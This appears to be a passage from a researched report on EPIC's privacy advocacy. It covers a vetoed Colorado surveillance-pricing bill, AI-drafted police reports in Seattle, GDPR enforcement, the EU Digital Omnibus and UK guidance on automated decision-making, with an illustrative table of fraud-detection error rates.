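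The letter's figures have similar limits. An investigation of the grocery delivery company Instacart found price experiments that could cost the average customer $1,200 a year, but the letter does not claim that Instacart used personal data to decide who paid more. A 2022 study found that gig drivers around Denver took home $5.49 an hour after expenses, but it did not show that personal data caused the low pay. One of the groups behind the study, Colorado Independent Drivers United, also campaigned for the bill.

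The signers also wanted individuals to be able to sue, because they thought companies paid little attention to privacy laws that only an attorney general could enforce. They cited Illinois, where a lawsuit under a biometric privacy law made the facial recognition company Clearview AI give up its private-sector customers.

NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, opposed the bill at the March hearing. It argued that the definitions would cover ordinary purchase histories and pricing software, and that shops might no longer be able to offer returning customers discounts based on past purchases. It also argued that penalties of up to $10,000 per transaction and a right to sue might lead companies to avoid Colorado altogether. NetChoice agreed that charging a diabetic more for medical supplies would be a serious harm, but wanted a narrower law against such abuses.

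A narrower law would be easier to comply with but probably harder to enforce, because someone would have to find out why an algorithm had charged a particular customer more. The bill avoided this by making companies prove that an exception applied.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1210* (2026) lists 33 people who spoke for the bill at that hearing, nine who spoke against it, and one who spoke for amending it. The committee approved the bill 7–6. The Senate passed an amended version 19–15 on May 6, and the House gave final approval 41–23 the next day.

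Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on June 2. He wrote in his veto letter that it "would punish differentially lower prices, not just higher prices", as quoted in The Colorado Sun's *Polis vetoes three progressive bills* (2026). He "found little comfort" in the exemptions, according to the Miami Herald. He also considered the bill redundant, because a new state law requires companies to tell people when they use AI in consequential decisions about them.

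EPIC answered in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill had exempted a long list of discounts. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the governor's first point, because the bill did ban some lower prices. Schroeder and her colleagues had defended banning them because secret individual coupons can hide a general price increase. The claim that the bill was redundant is weaker, since a shopper who learns that an algorithm set the price still has to pay it. EPIC urged the legislature to pass the bill again in its next session, after Polis's final year in office.

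### Police reports written with AI

Schroeder discussed a different risk, factual error, in a 2025 interview with KIRO Newsradio in Seattle. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) reports that an August 2024 complaint alleged a police sergeant had used ChatGPT, Grammarly and other AI tools to help write internal reports. Some were "Blue Team" reports, which supervisors use to review pursuits and uses of force.

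In KIRO 7's *Seattle's OPA urges SPD to create policy*, Schroeder said that police reports have to be accurate and AI is not reliably so. She also said that officers need to write down what they remember immediately after an event. If they instead review a software-produced report later, the longer delay can introduce discrepancies. She worried that this could help a dishonest officer and lead an honest one to change the account by accident.

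Her point about memory applies best to software that drafts the whole report. The sergeant admitted using AI, but said he used it only for grammar and tone and typed in the suggested edits by hand. Seattle's Office of Police Accountability found that he had written his own drafts and that there was not enough evidence of a policy violation. The case therefore illustrates her concern about accuracy better than her concern about memory.

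The King County prosecutor's office shared her doubts about AI drafting. It had already announced that it would not accept criminal referrals prepared with AI, because an unintentional error could make an officer look dishonest and ruin a case. A spokesperson expected the technology to become much more reliable, so the office's objection may be temporary. Schroeder's argument about memory would still apply to accurate software, because reading a finished account first may change how an officer remembers the event.

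In its April 2025 letter to the police chief, the Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025) also noted concerns about bias, transparency and the loss of human memory. It recommended that the department adopt an AI policy and consider requiring employees to disclose any use of AI in a report. When KIRO asked, the department was still working on a draft.

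## International privacy work and the defense of European rules

EPIC can send its views to regulators and lawmakers in the EU and UK, though it has no vote there. Britain's ICO accepts consultation responses from anyone. In one response, EPIC asked the ICO to cover police use of biometric data in its guidance and to add protections for the sale and sharing of biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *EPIC urges changes to UK ICO's biometric data guidance*.

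EPIC also signs joint letters and works through coalitions such as the TACD. In November 2025, the TACD warned that an upcoming European Commission package could dismantle core data protection rules, according to MLex's *EU Digital Omnibus would roll back GDPR and AI Act protections*. There is little public record of Schroeder's conversations with data protection authorities, so it is hard to tell what they achieve.

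In May 2024, Schroeder posted that EPIC had named the Brazilian campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira its International Privacy Champions. The campaign, whose name means roughly "get my face out of your sights", opposes facial recognition.

Three documents from 2025 and 2026 give more of the argument behind this work, though Schroeder signed none of them alone. She wrote an essay on the GDPR with Maria Villegas Bravo, a law fellow at EPIC. Ten organizations signed an appeal to EU leaders, and EPIC filed comments on British guidance in its own name. For the last two, the only words that are certainly Schroeder's are those quoted in EPIC's announcement of the appeal.

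### The GDPR after seven years

In *The Seven Year Itch*, Schroeder and Villegas Bravo (2025) credited the GDPR with making companies worldwide treat privacy as a right. Under the law, an organization may process personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. People can ask to see their data, have it corrected and, in some cases, have it deleted.

They wrote that the law protects anyone physically in the EU, such as a Canadian tourist in Paris looking up restaurants on Google. This is a simplification, because the law generally applies to a company outside Europe only if it targets people there or monitors their behavior.

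The essay counts at least 2,632 violations that led to enforcement action between May 2018 and May 2025, with fines of almost €6.2 billion. Ireland's data protection authority imposed the largest fine, €1.2 billion, on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The EU Court of Justice had struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for such transfers, in a separate decision in 2020, but Schroeder and Villegas Bravo wrote that a single decision did both.

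They conceded that enforcement has been slow and weak. The authority in the country where a company has its European base normally leads cases against it, and many American technology companies have chosen Ireland, partly for its taxes. In the law's first six months, Ireland received 1,928 complaints and issued no penalties. Nearly 86% of its cross-border complaints in 2021 ended in an "amicable resolution". As few as 1.3% of GDPR cases end in a fine.

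These figures may make enforcement look worse than it is. Someone who complains because a company ignored a request for their data may want only the data, and an amicable resolution can provide it. Ireland also imposed eight of the ten large fines that the essay lists, though it fined Meta the €1.2 billion only after the European Data Protection Board told it to.

Enforcement has since increased. Regulators issued more than 400 fines in 2025, a record according to Cooley's *GDPR at Eight* (2026). Derumier's *The make-or-break moment for EU data protection* describes a provisional deal that EU negotiators reached in June 2025 on a regulation to improve GDPR enforcement.

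Business critics complain more about the cost of complying than about weak enforcement. Schroeder and Villegas Bravo answered that the GDPR, and the many laws modeled on it, give companies one standard to build around. A company that has mapped its data for Europe will find it easier to comply elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for a multinational but less persuasive for a small firm that sells only at home. Schroeder's own survey also found that French and Czech authorities would classify the same clinical trial differently.

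Their answer on innovation is weaker. They wrote that if basic protections really stop companies from innovating, "these companies lack creativity". But the dispute is about how many products and firms the rules have deterred, and the essay has no evidence on this.

Their response to the complaint that Europe singles out American companies was more persuasive. The companies with the largest fines handle far more data than others and have broken the rules repeatedly. Regulators have also fined many European companies, as well as the Chinese-owned TikTok.

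Schroeder and Villegas Bravo expected the next threat to come from inside the EU. The Commission had just proposed easing record-keeping for smaller companies, and they had seen reports that it might next reopen the GDPR, the AI Act and the ePrivacy Directive, which covers cookies and private communications. They blamed lobbying by large technology companies but also acknowledged that Europe worried about depending on American technology. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to all three laws.

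### The Digital Omnibus and the American appeal

The Commission presented its package, the Digital Omnibus, as a way to save €5 billion in compliance costs by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). It also wanted to reduce "consent fatigue", the habit of clicking through cookie banners without reading them.

Official reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, both former Italian prime ministers, had supported the idea, arguing that EU rules were becoming too complex. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon agreed but found that only a few of the package's data provisions would simplify anything. He thought most would work against the Commission's own aims.

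EPIC's *Joint call* (2026) is an April 2026 letter to European leaders from EPIC and nine other US groups. Four of the nine are consumer groups: Consumer Action, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and the National Association of Consumer Advocates. The rest are Greenpeace USA, Fairplay, NextGen Competition, Rethink Trade and the Center for Digital Democracy.

The letter opposes the EU's "simplification" proposal and mentions the AI Act, data protection and private communications, so it almost certainly refers to the Digital Omnibus, though it does not use that name. The groups objected to reported plans to drop transparency safeguards from the AI Act and to exclude some high-risk products with built-in AI. They named no specific change to the GDPR.

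Most of the letter is about politics. The groups accused the Trump administration of using tariff threats and entry bans to weaken European enforcement. They argued that "simplifying" the laws under attack only helped the administration, which could present it as an admission that those laws stifle innovation. They had seen opponents use the same argument to defeat privacy bills in US states. The groups also had their own stake in the European laws because they had long pointed to Europe as a model for American law.

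The groups admitted that they could not know the Commission's motives. American pressure is a reason to be suspicious of the package, but it is not enough to judge whether a particular change is wise, because a bad rule is still worth repealing even if Washington also dislikes it.

In EPIC's announcement (2026), Schroeder called privacy "a fundamental human right" and said that the US government's failure to protect it should not lead other countries to lower their standards.

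The argument that European businesses must compete with American firms that face fewer rules is weak within Europe, because the GDPR also binds American firms that serve customers there. It is stronger in other markets, where a company based in the EU must still follow the GDPR for its foreign customers. Schroeder's principle also doesn't settle which rules the right requires; few people, for example, would call it a human rights violation to let a shop that only counts its visitors drop its cookie banner.

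In June 2026, EPIC joined a letter that dealt with the package more directly. In it, more than 20 groups, led by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, asked the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, to reconsider the GDPR changes. According to EPIC's *Council of the EU Must Prevent GDPR Changes From Eroding Privacy Rights* (2026), the groups feared the changes would weaken rights of access, protection for sensitive data and accountability for automated decisions.

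The Parliament approved the AI part of the package that month by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The measure postpones some obligations and removes overlapping rules for machinery, a change in the direction the April letter had warned about. But it also adds a ban on tools that make fake nude images of people.

The GDPR part is unfinished. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which was at issue in *EDPS v SRB*. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition. EPIC can claim little credit for this, because member states had opposed the change since February, two months before the American letter, and Europe's own data protection authorities had also objected to it.

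The Council accepted other changes, which would let companies use some sensitive data to develop and run AI systems, with added safeguards, and require consent for fewer kinds of cookies, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The privacy group noyb considers the AI changes a massive loophole. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, by contrast, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplification.

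The Parliament must settle its own position before negotiating with the Council. Its members have submitted more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The Parliament has paused its talks because of disputes inside its largest group, the center-right European People's Party, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*.

### Automated decisions in Britain

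Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The old rule prohibited significant decisions made solely by software, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox explained in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that, since February 5, 2026, organizations may generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March and took comments until May 29.

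The rules apply when software makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and no human is meaningfully involved. Refusing someone a benefit or an online loan would usually count, while recommending a film would not. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The organization must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, ask for human review, and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives organizations one month to act on a request, with two more months for complex cases.

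EPIC (2026) objected that the rules' narrow scope lets an organization claim that a human made a decision when an employee only pressed a button to approve whatever the software recommended. EPIC wanted the guidance to cover such cases.

On paper, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) already requires human involvement in automated decision-making to be active and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer should understand the system, have authority to change the outcome, and consider each case before the decision takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

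EPIC's worry is more convincing as a prediction of what organizations will do. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO studied recruitment at more than 30 employers. The ICO found that many described their software as only supporting human decisions, when often no human was meaningfully involved. Rejected applicants cannot easily tell whether anyone reviewed their case, so the safeguard depends on the ICO checking.

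EPIC also thought the ICO underestimated the burden on people who fight a wrong decision. They have to find the right procedure, collect evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support. Some mistakes cannot be undone, for example when an employer has already given the job to someone else. This is probably EPIC's best point, because a right to a reply within a month is of little use to someone who needs food this week.

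The draft also sets out what organizations should consider if they want to use automated decisions to influence children's behavior. EPIC replied that manipulating children is never acceptable, and asked for a ban on any automated decision-making about them. Such a ban would cover much more than manipulation. The ICO's examples include hospital software that decides which patients are most urgent, and the ban would seem to exclude children from it even if it worked well. The ICO probably could not impose the ban through guidance, which can only explain existing law.

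ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) acknowledges that with profiling "there will always be a margin of error" and tells organizations to weigh the risks. EPIC's central question was how much error is acceptable in life-changing decisions, and whether that means one person wrongly jailed, refused work or denied housing, or two. The question is fair for work and housing, but the jail example fits badly because Britain has separate data protection rules for law enforcement.

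An illustration with invented numbers shows why a low error rate can be misleading. Suppose an agency uses software to look for fraud in a million benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The software is right about 99% of the fraudulent claims and 99% of the honest ones:

| | Claims | Flagged as fraud |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 9,900 |

Half of the people the software flags have done nothing wrong. If the agency stops their payments automatically, and only one in ten contests the decision and wins, 8,910 honest people remain without benefits.

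But if human caseworkers wrongly flagged 3% of honest claims, they would accuse 29,700 honest people, three times as many as the software. In the summary of its comments, EPIC does not compare the software's error rate with that of caseworkers or say what rate would be acceptable. It argues instead that a human can explain a decision and take responsibility for it, which is a good reason to keep people involved even when software makes fewer mistakes.

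The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* (2026) suggests that organizations manually review a sample of automated decisions. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about ten errors, enough to reveal a problem but not to find most of the people affected. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.
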